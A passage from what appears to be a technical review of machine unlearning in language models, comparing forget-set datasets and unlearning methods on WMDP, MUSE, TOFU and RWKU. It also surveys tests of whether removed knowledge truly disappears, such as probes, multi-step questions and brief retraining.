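| Method | Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.09 | 47.21 | 63.77 | 73.09 |
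| RMU | Official | 28.42 | 26.32 | 59.09 | 72.59 |
| RMU | Textbook | 32.99 | 27.22 | 45.03 | 71.49 |
| RMU | BiForget | 26.54 | 28.58 | 62.70 | 72.58 |
| ELM | Official | 32.21 | 27.13 | 61.63 | 70.06 |
| ELM | Textbook | 60.21 | 45.29 | 60.14 | 70.15 |
| ELM | BiForget | 29.32 | 33.87 | 57.27 | 70.24 |
| OBLIVIATE | Official | 32.13 | 25.72 | 61.65 | 64.89 |
| OBLIVIATE | Textbook | 59.23 | 27.98 | 57.48 | 71.27 |
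| OBLIVIATE | BiForget | 24.43 | 26.52 | 61.02 | 70.12 |

With every method, BiForget had the lowest biosecurity accuracy and the official data had the lowest cybersecurity accuracy. With RMU, both datasets brought biosecurity accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. The official data left about 7% of the model's original advantage over guessing and BiForget left about 3%, so the two did equally well in practice. BiForget's more useful result with RMU was that MMLU stayed at 62.70%, almost its original level.

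With OBLIVIATE, BiForget's lead in biosecurity was larger, at 7.7 points. This is good evidence for generated data because the official set contains the sources of the questions. In cybersecurity, BiForget trailed by 0.8 to 6.7 points, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the target model's weaker knowledge of the subject.

### The same data in both papers

Xu and colleagues included the textbook, keyword and filtered sets as baselines, so both papers report results for Llama-3-8B unlearning the same datasets with RMU and ELM. The figures are percent accuracy on the subject being removed.

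| Method and subject | Forget set | Zhu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biosecurity | Official | 27.8 | 28.4 |
| RMU, biosecurity | Textbook | 49.2 | 33.0 |
| RMU, biosecurity | Filtered | 56.7 | 55.8 |
| RMU, biosecurity | Keyword | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | Official | 24.0 | 26.3 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | Textbook | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | Filtered | 46.7 | 46.9 |
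| RMU, cybersecurity | Keyword | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| ELM, biosecurity | Official | 56.7 | 32.2 |
| ELM, biosecurity | Textbook | 45.0 | 60.2 |
| ELM, biosecurity | Filtered | 39.6 | 68.8 |
| ELM, biosecurity | Keyword | 51.3 | 65.5 |
| ELM, cybersecurity | Official | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| ELM, cybersecurity | Textbook | 35.9 | 45.3 |
| ELM, cybersecurity | Filtered | 45.5 | 46.3 |
| ELM, cybersecurity | Keyword | 35.2 | 46.3 |

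With RMU, seven of the eight results agree to within 2.3 points, and the four datasets rank in the same order in both papers. With ELM, only two of the eight agree that closely. In ELM's biosecurity results, the filtered papers go from first to last and the official data from last to first, while the textbook stays second and the keyword facts third.

The most obvious possible explanation is tuning. Any unlearning method can be set to make a model forget more, but this also does more damage to its other abilities. The ELM results with filtered papers fit this explanation. GSM8K accuracy fell from 75.3% to 49.3% in the run that lowered biosecurity accuracy to 39.6%, but hardly changed in the run that left biosecurity accuracy at 68.8%.

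It doesn't explain the official data under ELM. Xu and colleagues got accuracy down to 32.2% and kept MMLU at 61.6%, while Zhu and colleagues searched 36 combinations for high utility and found nothing close to this. It also doesn't easily explain the one disagreement under RMU. In the run where the textbook brought accuracy down to 33.0%, MMLU was badly damaged, falling to 45.0%. Even so, that run would have a higher utility than the 15.54 that Zhu and colleagues report unless TriviaQA had fallen by more than about 36%, and in their own RMU runs on Llama-3 it never fell by more than 8%. Zhu and colleagues should therefore have selected such a result if their search had found one.

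The two sets of runs must therefore differ in some other way. Xu and colleagues list nearly the same ranges of settings, taken from the earlier paper, but they don't report the number of training steps or how they chose settings within those ranges. They may also have removed both security subjects from one model, since their table has a single MMLU score for each pair of security scores. Zhu and colleagues removed the subjects separately, and the cybersecurity textbook alone reduced Llama-3's MMLU score from 63.8% to 51.0% under RMU. Removing both at once could therefore account for some of the extra damage.

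A dataset's rank in either paper therefore depends partly on the settings it was run with. In biosecurity, the textbook beat the official data only on Llama-3 with ELM, and the later result for the official data suggests that its earlier run was unusually poor. BiForget's lead over the textbook under ELM is also partly luck. BiForget scored 29.3% and the textbook 60.2%, but Zhu and colleagues got the textbook down to 45.0%, which halves the lead, though with a much lower MMLU score.

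The safest findings, because they hold in both papers, are that on Llama-3 with RMU the official data removes more biosecurity knowledge than the textbook, and the textbook removes more than the filtered papers or the keyword facts. For everything else, a fair comparison would give each dataset the same search and publish the whole curve of forgetting against damage, as Zhu and colleagues do for two of their combinations.

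### Harry Potter against a retrained reference

MUSE provides a model that never saw the material, and Xu and colleagues used it for their Harry Potter experiment. WMDP and the Harry Potter questions that Zhu and colleagues used don't come with such a model. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and measure how much the model's words overlap with the correct text.

| Method | Forget set | Reciting the novels | Questions about the novels | Utility |
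|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | – | 14.30 | 28.90 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | Novels | 11.19 | 10.12 | 11.98 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | Textbook | 11.76 | 15.26 | 9.23 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | BiForget | 11.13 | 14.76 | 20.71 |
| NPO + KL | Novels | 11.03 | 12.42 | 14.49 |
| NPO + KL | Textbook | 11.92 | 12.49 | 9.33 |
| NPO + KL | BiForget | 11.37 | 12.75 | 20.77 |
| OBLIVIATE | Novels | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.05 |
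| OBLIVIATE | Textbook | 1.06 | 0.00 | 5.58 |
| OBLIVIATE | BiForget | 0.00 | 0.00 | 15.58 |

The KL term penalises the model for changing its predictions on the retain set. Without it, gradient ascent and NPO ruined the model with every forget set, so the table omits those runs.

Xu and colleagues mark the lowest scores for recitation and questions as the best. But a model that never trained on the novels still scores 28.90 on questions about them, partly because it learned about Harry Potter from other sources. A score of 0 therefore means that the model answers worse than if it had never read the books, usually because it can no longer answer much at all. Every result in the table falls below this reference. Judged by distance from it, the textbook and BiForget did slightly better than the novels under both KL methods, the reverse of the ranking by lowest score.

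BiForget kept the most utility with all three methods, but its best score, 20.77, is 28% of the reference's, which is too low for practical use.

As *Forget What Comes Next* explains, MUSE measures utility with questions about a held-out part of the retain set, which for the books is the fan-written Harry Potter encyclopedia. A forget set generated from the keyword "Harry Potter" is meant to remove the whole subject, so some of the lost utility is an intended result of a domain-level request. Zhu and colleagues measured general ability with mathematics, trivia and academic questions, which is why their Harry Potter results look much less destructive.

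BiForget's lead in utility may also come from the size of its Harry Potter set, which is much smaller than the other two. With the batch size of 32 that Xu and colleagues used for the KL methods, one pass takes about 129 updates for BiForget's set, 263 for the novels and 650 for the textbook. If every run made the same number of passes, the model trained on BiForget's data received about half as many updates as the one trained on the novels and a fifth as many as the one trained on the textbook. With all three methods, utility falls as the set gets larger. Training on each set for the same number of updates would show how much of the lead comes from the quality of the text.

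The two papers disagree here as well. Zhu and colleagues found the textbook better than the novels, but in all three comparisons above, the textbook kept less utility than the novels. The papers used different methods, target models and tests, so either result could be right for its own setting.

### Larger and newer models

All these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. In August 2026 Jha and colleagues published tests on models with up to 32 billion, including Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-32B. They retrieved their forget sets, passages related to songs and books, from large text collections instead of generating them. But unlike the two earlier papers, they systematically held each forget set fixed and changed only the unlearning method.

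The measure was how far unlearning reduced the number of passages that a model could continue word for word. For one type of search, averaged over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the reduction was 10.5% with SimNPO and 32.8% with RMU. It was 98.2% with UNDIAL, which trains the model on its own original predictions after making the words in the forget set less likely. Because the results varied so much by method, testing with SimNPO alone would have understated the data's usefulness.

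The ranking of the forget sets also changed with the unlearning method. That type of search produced the best of the three retrieved sets under SimNPO and UNDIAL but the worst under RMU. The same instability appears between the two textbook comparisons, but here it occurred within a single experiment that used the same models throughout.

None of the combinations was selective. UNDIAL also removed 83.5% of the passages from works outside the suppression request. Selectivity improved slightly with model size. With the same search and SimNPO, the share of passages that Olmo-3-32B lost was 12 percentage points higher for the requested works than for the others, while Gemma-3-12B lost nearly equal shares of both.

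Results for individual people also depend on the unlearning method. With gradient ascent on TOFU, the facts that CONFS drew from the target model separated target authors from retained ones much better than the original questions did. When Kim and colleagues repeated the test with gradient difference, the original questions did better. The probability of a correct answer was 0.395 higher for retained authors than for target authors with the original questions, and 0.260 higher with CONFS. Gradient difference adds training on the retain set, which apparently prevents much of the damage that the original questions caused under gradient ascent.

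*RepSelect* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 20 simple sentences for each WMDP test question, all restating the fact behind it with as little other text as possible. The experimenters used only three of the 20 because adding more made unlearning worse, and they suspect that the first sentences were better. They also report that leaving out unnecessary text greatly reduced the damage to the model. This is evidence against using textbook chapters, which are mostly explanation. However, sentences written from the test questions can't show whether forgetting spreads to the rest of a subject, and a real request to unlearn a whole subject comes with no list of questions.

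## Testing whether the target knowledge is gone

The results so far count how often an unlearned model answers a fixed set of questions. A low score may mean that the model has lost the knowledge, but it may also mean that the model has learned to refuse, lost only its usual way of phrasing the answer, or become too damaged to answer anything. Asking different questions can rule out some of these explanations, but ruling out the others requires examining the model's internals or retraining it.

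### What a low score can hide

Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, built models that contained certain facts by design, then checked which tests could detect them. Kaleem taught two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the birth cities of 108 invented people and chose 48 of the people as unlearning targets. Kaleem then ran unlearning on some copies with their lower layers frozen, so that only the upper layers could change. The lower layers still processed each name exactly as before, so these copies kept the knowledge but stopped expressing it. For reference, Kaleem also retrained a model without any facts about the 48 people.

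Kaleem compared the models using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen person scores higher in one model than in the other. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores don't distinguish the models. The frozen copies scored 0.52 to 0.55 against the reference on direct questions and 0.51 to 0.58 on reworded ones. Anyone who saw only the answers would have concluded that the frozen copies had forgotten. Hong, Yu and colleagues had already criticised the field for relying on behaviour without monitoring what stays inside the model, in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024).

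### Keeping the test apart from the forget set

Test questions written with the forget set's own prompts make forgetting look better than it is, partly because they share the set's format. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, removed 200 facts each from Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their test presents a statement with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They ran five unlearning methods, each with full fine-tuning and with low-rank adapters, and trained on either plain sentences or questions in the test's format.

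On a score from 0 (no forgetting) to 1 (complete forgetting), Llama averaged about 0.10 after training on sentences and 0.45 after training on test-style questions. Qwen averaged 0.31 and 0.49. The difference did not appear in every run, but where it did, the model had often just stopped saying "Yes". With gradient ascent and full fine-tuning, Llama's score rose from 0.157 to 0.796 when the training format matched the test, while the share of nearby facts it answered the same way as before unlearning fell from 95% to 26%.

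The questions would also miss whatever the forget set misses. Suppose a developer asks the target model about the "significance" of things in Harry Potter, and its answers never mention Peeves, the Hogwarts poltergeist. Neither the forget set nor a test generated from the same prompts will then cover Peeves, so the model could pass the test and still be able to answer questions about him.

For a domain-level request, the simplest remedy is to hold back some seeds, perhaps one in five, and use them only for testing. Text about other seeds may still mention the held-back ones, so the developer should search the forget set for their names. For an instance-level request, every fact has to go into the forget set, so the developer can hold back wordings and question formats instead. In both cases, the developer should first check that the original model can answer every test question, since a question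 it couldn't answer before unlearning can't be used to measure forgetting.

### Covering the subject

*From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai et al., 2026) presents LUCID, a method that generates test questions from a knowledge graph. Each link in the graph states one fact, such as (Harry Potter, attends, Hogwarts School). A model extracts links from the forget set and the retain set, and LUCID deletes any that occur in both. The open model DeepSeek-V3 then uses each remaining link and its source passage to write roughly four questions, such as "Which school does Harry Potter attend?"

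MUSE has two forget sets, with 100 questions for each. Jiang and colleagues used the graphs to measure how much of each set the questions cover.

| | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in the forget set | 24,763 | 41,123 |
| Covered by MUSE's questions | 193 (0.78%) | 2,922 (7.11%) |
| Facts left after removing overlap with the retain set | 16,912 | 27,254 |
| Covered by MUSE's questions | 102 (0.60%) | 473 (1.74%) |
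| Questions written by LUCID | 69,609 | 111,855 |

Even these percentages overstate MUSE's coverage, because a fact counts as covered if the names at both ends of its link match names in MUSE's questions, whatever those questions ask. If each question tests one fact, 100 questions can cover at most 0.24% of the facts in the books. The 7.11% figure is probably higher because the same few characters often appear together.

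The next table compares the two tests on the books. An answer counts as correct if it contains every word of the reference answer.

| Unlearning method | Correct on MUSE | Fall | Correct on LUCID | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | – | 4,729 | – |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 6 | 76% | 3,490 | 26% |
| NPO + KL | 4 | 84% | 3,447 | 27% |
| NPO + training on the retain set | 0 | 100% | 1,435 | 70% |

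Jiang and colleagues stress that LUCID finds over a hundred times as many remembered facts as MUSE, but it also uses about a thousand times as many questions. The percentages are more worrying. With two of the methods, the model appears to have lost about 80% of what it could answer when tested on MUSE's questions, but only about a quarter when tested on LUCID's. This gap is too large to be due to chance.

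However, some of LUCID's remaining correct answers may be guesses, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how many questions a retrained reference model answers correctly for comparison. The questions also contain errors. In a manual check, only 61% of the facts extracted from the books were accurate, and 84% of the answers agreed with the source.

A few hundred questions, drawn at random from a complete list of facts, would estimate the overall rate of remembering quite well, so a good test doesn't need 100,000. A very small sample could miss knowledge the model still has. If a model remembers 3% of the facts, it has about a 5% chance of failing all 100 questions in a random sample, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. For the books, 3% would be about 800 facts. The full set of questions is useful for finding out which facts those are.

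Removing the overlap matters because a model retrained without the forget set would still learn the shared facts from the retain set. For example, one MUSE question is about the year the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland, and the answer, 1472, appears in both news sets. After gradient ascent with KL, the model answered 10.5% of the news questions correctly with the overlap included and 5.3% without it. Leaving the overlap in makes unlearning look less effective, although Jiang and colleagues write at one point that it makes unlearning look more effective.

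Excluding facts that also appear in the retain set can remove too much from the test when the request is to forget a whole domain. MUSE's retain set for the Harry Potter books is the fan encyclopedia, so the test may leave out the well-known facts that a developer wants the model to forget. That developer should keep the overlapping facts and exclude only what a model could know without any Harry Potter text.

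### Rewording, reversal and one-step inference

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model should forget related knowledge along with the samples it was trained to forget. The version published in 2026 tests 15 unlearning methods on three datasets. Some of its questions reword a fact, reverse it, or require one step of inference. The table applies these tests, and two more that other researchers use, to the fact that Sirius Black is Harry Potter's godfather.

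| Test | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Who is Harry Potter's godfather? | Sirius Black |
| Reworded | Whom did James and Lily Potter choose as godfather to their son? | Sirius Black |
| Reversed | Who is Sirius Black's godson? | Harry Potter |
| One-step inference | In which prison was Harry's godfather held? | Azkaban |
| Two-step | Who is the godfather of the boy whose owl is called Hedwig? | Sirius Black |
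| Alias | Who is the godfather of the Boy Who Lived? | Sirius Black |

If a model fails a direct question but answers a reworded version, it still has the knowledge and has only stopped responding to particular wording. This is likely when the forget set repeats one template, as with TOFU's original questions.

The reversed question, whose answer is "Harry Potter", tests whether unlearning only made the name "Sirius Black" less likely. If Sirius is always the answer in the forget set and never the subject of the question, training has little effect on the probability of "Harry Potter". But Harry is the obvious guess for any question about the novels, so a less famous pair of characters would make a better test. Calderon and colleagues found that intact models often fail reversed questions too, which is another reason to try each question on the original model.

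To answer the inference question, the model has to identify the godfather and then recall where he was imprisoned. A correct answer suggests that it still has both facts, although "Azkaban" is easy to guess because it is the best-known prison in the novels. A wrong answer could mean that either fact is gone, so the developer should also ask where Sirius Black was imprisoned. The model should still answer this second question correctly after an instance-level request about the godfather, but not after a domain-level request.

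### Multi-step questions and aliases

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, build their test from the original model's own answers. If the target is the novelist Stephen King, they ask the model about King and split its answer into facts, such as that he wrote *The Shining*. They then ask about the new names that appear, such as the book's protagonist, Jack Torrance. The model also helps merge different names for the same thing and discard items that have little to do with King.

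To keep the graph from growing too fast, each level adds only a fraction $\alpha$ as many items as the level before. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and an average of 57.6 items on the first level, three levels give

$$57.6 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2) \approx 140.5$$

items per person. Building a graph took between 228 and 1,942 model calls, but the same graph can serve for every later unlearning run on that model.

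A one-step question about Stephen King asks who wrote *The Shining*. A two-step question asks who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance, and a three-step question replaces Torrance's name with his job, winter caretaker of the Overlook Hotel. Shah and colleagues tested 12 unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B with a sample of 100 questions of each kind about the people in RWKU. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

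| Model | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6 | 97.2 | 84.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 19.3 | 23.8 | 31.2 |
| NPO + KL | 17.8 | 22.3 | 31.4 |
| Logit difference | 11.2 | 18.7 | 28.1 |
| Task vectors | 28.3 | 44.5 | 54.1 |
| Average of all 12 methods | 20.1 | 27.0 | 33.9 |

Logit difference trains a small assistant model and subtracts its predictions from the target model's. Task vectors subtract the weight changes that come from training on the forget set. With all 12 methods, the model answered more questions correctly when the questions had more steps, although the original model scored lowest on three-step questions. On average, accuracy after unlearning was 20% of the original model's on one-step questions and 40% on three-step questions.

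Aliases had a smaller effect. Replacing the intermediate name in the two-step questions with an alias raised average accuracy from 27.0% to 29.4%, and accuracy rose for every method. Prompting the model to solve the questions step by step left accuracy at 26.9%.

To explain the multi-step results, Shah and colleagues examined the layers where each name emerges in the original model. For a one-step question, the author's name emerges in the middle layers. For a two-step question, the book emerges in layers 1 to 11 and the author in layers 12 to 32. They suggest that unlearning disrupts the middle-layer route and leaves the later one intact. This is plausible, but because the analysis covers the original model, it doesn't show which route an unlearned model takes.

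A simpler possible explanation is that the model associates the Overlook Hotel directly with Stephen King, without relying on the link through *The Shining*. The "three-step" question would then test a single fact that the forget set omitted. Searching the forget set for text that links the hotel to King would help distinguish the two explanations. If there is none, the developer should add some before blaming the unlearning method.

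Simple questions may be good enough for choosing between methods, even though they understate how much knowledge remains. The 12 methods ranked similarly on the new test and on RWKU's own questions, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

The graph is also incomplete, as its questions covered about 78% of those in RWKU and 66% of those in TOFU. Shah and colleagues warn that expert knowledge is much harder to draw out. A forget set from CONFS or MAGE also starts from what the target model says about a person, so it may well omit the same facts as the test. Anyone using those pipelines should add test questions from an outside source.

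*Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) found that adversarial prompting can also bring out Harry Potter details from models that seem to have unlearned them.

### Inferring the fact from what remains

A model can lose a fact but retain enough related facts for someone to infer it. Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that no longer identifies Mount Fuji as a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters.

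To look for such clues, they present the model with statements about related things and record the probabilities it gives to "Yes", "No" and "Unknown". They adjust these probabilities to match how often the model is right, then measure its uncertainty as

$$H = -\sum_{i} P_i \log_2 P_i$$

where $i$ runs over the three options. A statement counts as known if the model chooses "Yes" and $H$ is at most 1. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, $H$ is about 0.57 and the statement counts. If they are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, $H$ is 1.5 and it doesn't.

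The statements that pass form a small graph $G$ of paths, up to three links long, between the two ends of the target fact. A judge model, OpenAI's o4-mini, sees only this graph and gives a rating $f$ from 0 to 5 for how well it supports the target fact. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in the rating:

$$\text{UES} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(G_{\text{before}}) - f(G_{\text{after}})}{f(G_{\text{before}})}\right]$$

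If the rating drops from 5 to 4, the score is 0.2. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also calculate a direct score, for which the judge sees only the model's confidence in the target fact.

In the Harry Potter example, a model might deny that Sirius is Harry's godfather but accept that Sirius signed Harry's permission form for school trips, that a parent or guardian must sign the form, and that Harry's parents are dead. The judge could conclude that Sirius is Harry's guardian, which nearly reveals the fact the model denied.

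In all 40 combinations of model, method and training format, the score was lower than the direct score when the judge could use related facts, and in 33 of them it was at least 20% lower. With the SCRUB method, when training used sentences and low-rank adapters, the score fell from 0.715 to 0.516 on Qwen and from 0.211 to 0.033 on Llama. Some of the largest percentage falls mean little because the direct score was already close to zero, as in one case where the score fell from 0.027 to 0.007.

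The judge may also count a plausible guess as an inference. In one published example, the model had unlearned that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto, but it still accepted that the firm is known for a property company and that this company owns the building. Those two facts make the unlearned one likely but don't prove it. Wei and colleagues compared the judge's ratings for 50 facts with those of three PhD students and found a strong correlation, although the students sometimes missed connections in large graphs and the judge sometimes missed multi-step inferences.

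A low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean that unlearning failed. Even a reference model retrained without "Mount Fuji is a volcano" might score low, because it could still know about the crater and draw the same conclusion. That may be acceptable for a copyright request about a particular text, but for a private fact it means the request was too narrow, and the forget set should also include the facts that imply it.

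### What internal activations can reveal

Probes and the logit lens are two common ways to look inside a model. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's activations. The logit lens feeds a middle layer's activations straight into the model's output step, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Probes on the last layer and the logit lens both detected the knowledge that Kaleem had left in the frozen copies. Compared with the retrained reference, the probes had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 and the logit lens had 0.88 to 1.00. Kaleem scored each probe only on people who were not in its training data, so the probe could not score well by memorising someone's birth city.

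However, probes missed some of the remaining knowledge. After NPO or RMU on Qwen3, they gave an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.62, close to the reference, yet brief retraining restored the facts faster than a model that had never learned them could learn them. Failure to detect knowledge with a probe is therefore only weak evidence that it is gone, although a successful probe is good evidence that it remains.

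The kind of probe matters too. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), a different paper from the one by Wei and colleagues, trains a decoder at each layer to write out the answer in words. Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, it found that unlearning mainly stopped the output layers from using the knowledge and did not erase it from the activations. It also points out that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while its activations still contain the answers. The decoder might learn answers during its own training, so developers who use this test should score it on facts left out of that training and repeat it on a model that never learned those facts.

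Measuring how far the activations have moved is less informative. Kaleem tried a rule that counts a change as specific to the target if activations move at least 1.5 times as far on forget text as on control text. On GPT-2, the rule rejected LEACE, even though that method provably removes all the information a linear probe could use. On Qwen3, it accepted a frozen copy that still held the facts.

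A check that takes less work uses only the model's output probabilities. There is no reason for a model that never learned someone's birthplace to give the true city a lower probability than other cities. Every unlearned model in Kaleem's experiments gave the true city a far lower probability than the reference did. On Qwen3, RMU lowered the average log-probability by 7.8, which makes the city about 2,400 times less likely, and NPO lowered it by at least 23. Part of NPO's drop was general damage, since probabilities also fell for people none of the models had learned about, but they fell further for the target people.

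Making an answer this unlikely can also reveal it. If a model rates 11 cities as plausible and Paris as almost impossible, Paris is probably the answer. The check also requires a retrained reference model, which is rarely available for real facts.

### Brief retraining

If a little fine-tuning restores the knowledge, unlearning probably suppressed it rather than removed it. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested this on Yi-6B, an open model, with scientific abstracts and program code as the text to forget. The first two rows of the table show gradient ascent at two learning rates after 100 successive unlearning requests. The last two combine gradient ascent and training on the retain set with WAGLE, which updates only the most influential parameters. All figures are percent accuracy.

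| Unlearning run | Text used for retraining | Forget set: before, unlearned, retrained | Retain set: before, unlearned, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, moderate rate | Forget set | 78.9, 9.1, 80.0 | 65.5, 6.2, 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, high rate | Forget set | 78.9, 0.0, 2.1 | 65.5, 0.0, 1.8 |
| WAGLE | Half the retain set | 78.9, 37.8, 46.9 | 65.5, 55.9, 58.3 |
| WAGLE, higher rate | Unrelated text | 78.9, 27.8, 31.5 | 65.5, 51.4, 53.5 |

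In the first row, unlearning appeared to destroy the model, but brief retraining restored it. The recovery on the forget set isn't conclusive, because training on that text would teach something even to a model that had never seen it. The recovery on the retain set is stronger evidence. The retraining didn't include that text, so the ability must have survived somewhere in the model.

The model in the second row could not recover, but it had lost everything else too. The WAGLE runs come closest to lasting, selective removal, but their test was easier because the retraining used none of the forget set. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

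Xu, Yue and colleagues also measured how far each layer's activations had moved along their two main directions of variation. The average distance was 11.5 in the first run and 133 in the second, so this distance could help predict, before retraining, which model would recover. But like the rule Kaleem tried, it shouldn't be used as a test of removal.

Kaleem's retraining test fine-tunes the model on half of the forgotten people and tests it on the other half, so it doesn't reteach the facts being tested. A control run uses people the model never learned about. One invented person's birthplace gives no clue to another's, so any gain beyond the control's should come from knowledge that remained after unlearning.

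In this test, the frozen copies had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.80 against the reference, RMU had 0.82 on Qwen3, and NPO had 0.58 to 0.69 across the two models. With only 48 people, a value near 0.6 is weak evidence by itself, although all five NPO runs differed from chance in the same direction. RMU's result is much clearer. The models are very small, the facts are one word long, and Kaleem retrained only one reference model for this comparison, so the exact values may not carry over to larger models.

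*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) also found that fine-tuning restored suppressed knowledge especially well, and none of the unlearning methods it tested was immune to attack. This matters most for models whose weights are public or whose provider lets customers fine-tune them. If users can only send prompts, a developer might accept suppression that holds up under the question-based tests.

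### Choosing tests and acting on the results

| Test | Domain-level request | Instance-level request |
|---|---|---|
| Facts held back from the forget set | The main test of whether forgetting spreads | Not possible |
| Rewording and reversal | A random sample of facts | Every fact |
| Multi-step questions and aliases | The main characters and events | Every fact |
| Inference from related facts | Less useful, since most related facts are targets too | Important for private facts |
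| Brief retraining | Train on half the held-back facts and test on the rest | Only if there are enough facts to split |

A large gap between the model's accuracy on facts in the forget set and on facts held back from it is the clearest sign that more data is needed. Suppose the original model answers 90% of the questions about both groups correctly. If unlearning reduces this to 10% for the forget set and 55% for the held-back facts, the method works on the facts in the forget set, but forgetting has only partly spread to the others. The developer should generate text about more seeds, starting with the topics of the questions the model still answers. If the scores are instead 50% and 55%, the method works poorly even on the forget set, and adding more facts is unlikely to help. Stronger settings or another method would be a better next step.

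If the model fails direct questions but still answers other types, the forget set needs different data about the same facts. If the model answers reworded questions, the set needs more wordings. If it answers reversed questions, the set needs question-answer pairs with the subject and the answer swapped.

When a model passes every question-based test but quickly relearns the facts, the unlearning method is probably the cause. Training Kaleem's frozen copies on more questions, however many, would not have changed their lower layers.

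After adding data to the forget set, the developer should rerun unlearning from the original model, because damage from successive rounds can accumulate. The test also needs new questions, since the forget set now includes the facts that exposed the gap.

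## Measuring what the model lost by mistake

Unlearning with a synthetic forget set can remove knowledge unintentionally, because much of the set's text is general explanation. For example, a forget set for cybersecurity can include a harmless textbook chapter on why companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails. The unlearning method treats this chapter the same way as a passage about carrying out an attack, so the model loses some of the ideas and vocabulary that both use.

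A broad retain set such as WikiText does little to prevent this, because the retain loss protects only the knowledge the model uses to predict those texts. If a run draws 1,600 WikiText passages and one in 1,000 is about computer security, the model trains on only one or two passages about the subject most at risk.

### A large loss behind a steady average

Zhu and colleagues report the clearest case. After representation rerouting (RR) with the cybersecurity textbook, Llama-3's average general ability changed by only 0.04%. But its accuracy on the computer security questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell from 77.0% to 35.0%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

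The average barely registers this because computer security supplies only 100 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, and MMLU is one of three tests in the average. Losing 42 correct answers changes the average by

$$\frac{1}{3}\times\frac{42/14{,}042}{0.638}\approx 0.16\%$$

Small gains on the other two tests, GSM8K and TriviaQA, were enough to cancel it.

The table gives Llama-3's accuracy in percent after RR. The cybersecurity and biosecurity runs were separate.

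| Forget set | Cybersecurity runs: target | Cybersecurity runs: computer security | Biosecurity runs: target | Biosecurity runs: college biology | Biosecurity runs: college medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 77.0 | 71.0 | 74.3 | 63.0 |
| Official | 25.2 | 22.7 | 29.2 | 57.6 | 43.0 |
| Textbook | 25.7 | 35.0 | 37.7 | 73.4 | 59.9 |
| Filtered | 26.9 | 26.3 | 26.8 | 29.4 | 27.6 |
| Keyword | 29.6 | 30.0 | 67.2 | 74.8 | 62.4 |

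The curated cybersecurity data did more damage than the textbook, leaving computer security at 22.7%, so generic synthetic text can't be the only cause.

In biosecurity, unlearning with the textbook lowered the model's college biology score by only 0.9 points, about one question, partly because it also removed less of the target knowledge than the official data did. The choice of exam probably matters too, since a computer security exam covers many of the same topics as a cybersecurity textbook, while college biology is largely about cells, genetics and evolution. MMLU's virology questions would be a closer test. The unlearning method also matters, since erasure of language memory (ELM) with the same textbook lowered the college biology score to 52.8%.

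One result suggests that a model can lose the target knowledge and keep closely related knowledge. Representation misdirection (RMU) with the cybersecurity textbook as the forget set cut Mistral's target accuracy from 41.5% to 24.4%, but its computer security score only from 66.0% to 64.7%. This result needs repeating because MMLU may have missed damage in these runs. Total MMLU was between 59.6% and 59.8% for all five forget sets, even the one that cut GSM8K from 50.2% to 4.5%.

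Collateral damage also depends on the target model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models that differ in how much internal structure the forget and retain subjects share. At the same level of forgetting, the most entangled model lost roughly four times as much retained performance as the least entangled ones with two methods, and 1.3 times as much with a third.

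### When the subject itself is the target

Whether 35% in computer security counts as damage depends on the request. If someone wants a model to forget cybersecurity, most of that exam is part of the target, and a score near guessing is a success. If the aim is to remove help for attackers, the model has also lost knowledge that defenders need. The textbook pipeline's keyword, "cybersecurity", doesn't distinguish between these requests.

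A developer can measure the unwanted loss by labelling the exam questions before unlearning. Suppose reviewers decide that 20 of the 100 computer security questions cover material the model should forget. Those 20 can account for at most 20 of the 42 lost answers, so at least 22 of the losses are unwanted.

The boundary is easier to draw for Harry Potter, but Zhu and colleagues did not test related subjects in that case. Their models may have lost knowledge of other fantasy novels without any effect on the reported scores.

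### Searching for knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for such losses directly in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, presented at NeurIPS. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the forget set can't answer, and that the original model answers well but the unlearned model answers badly.

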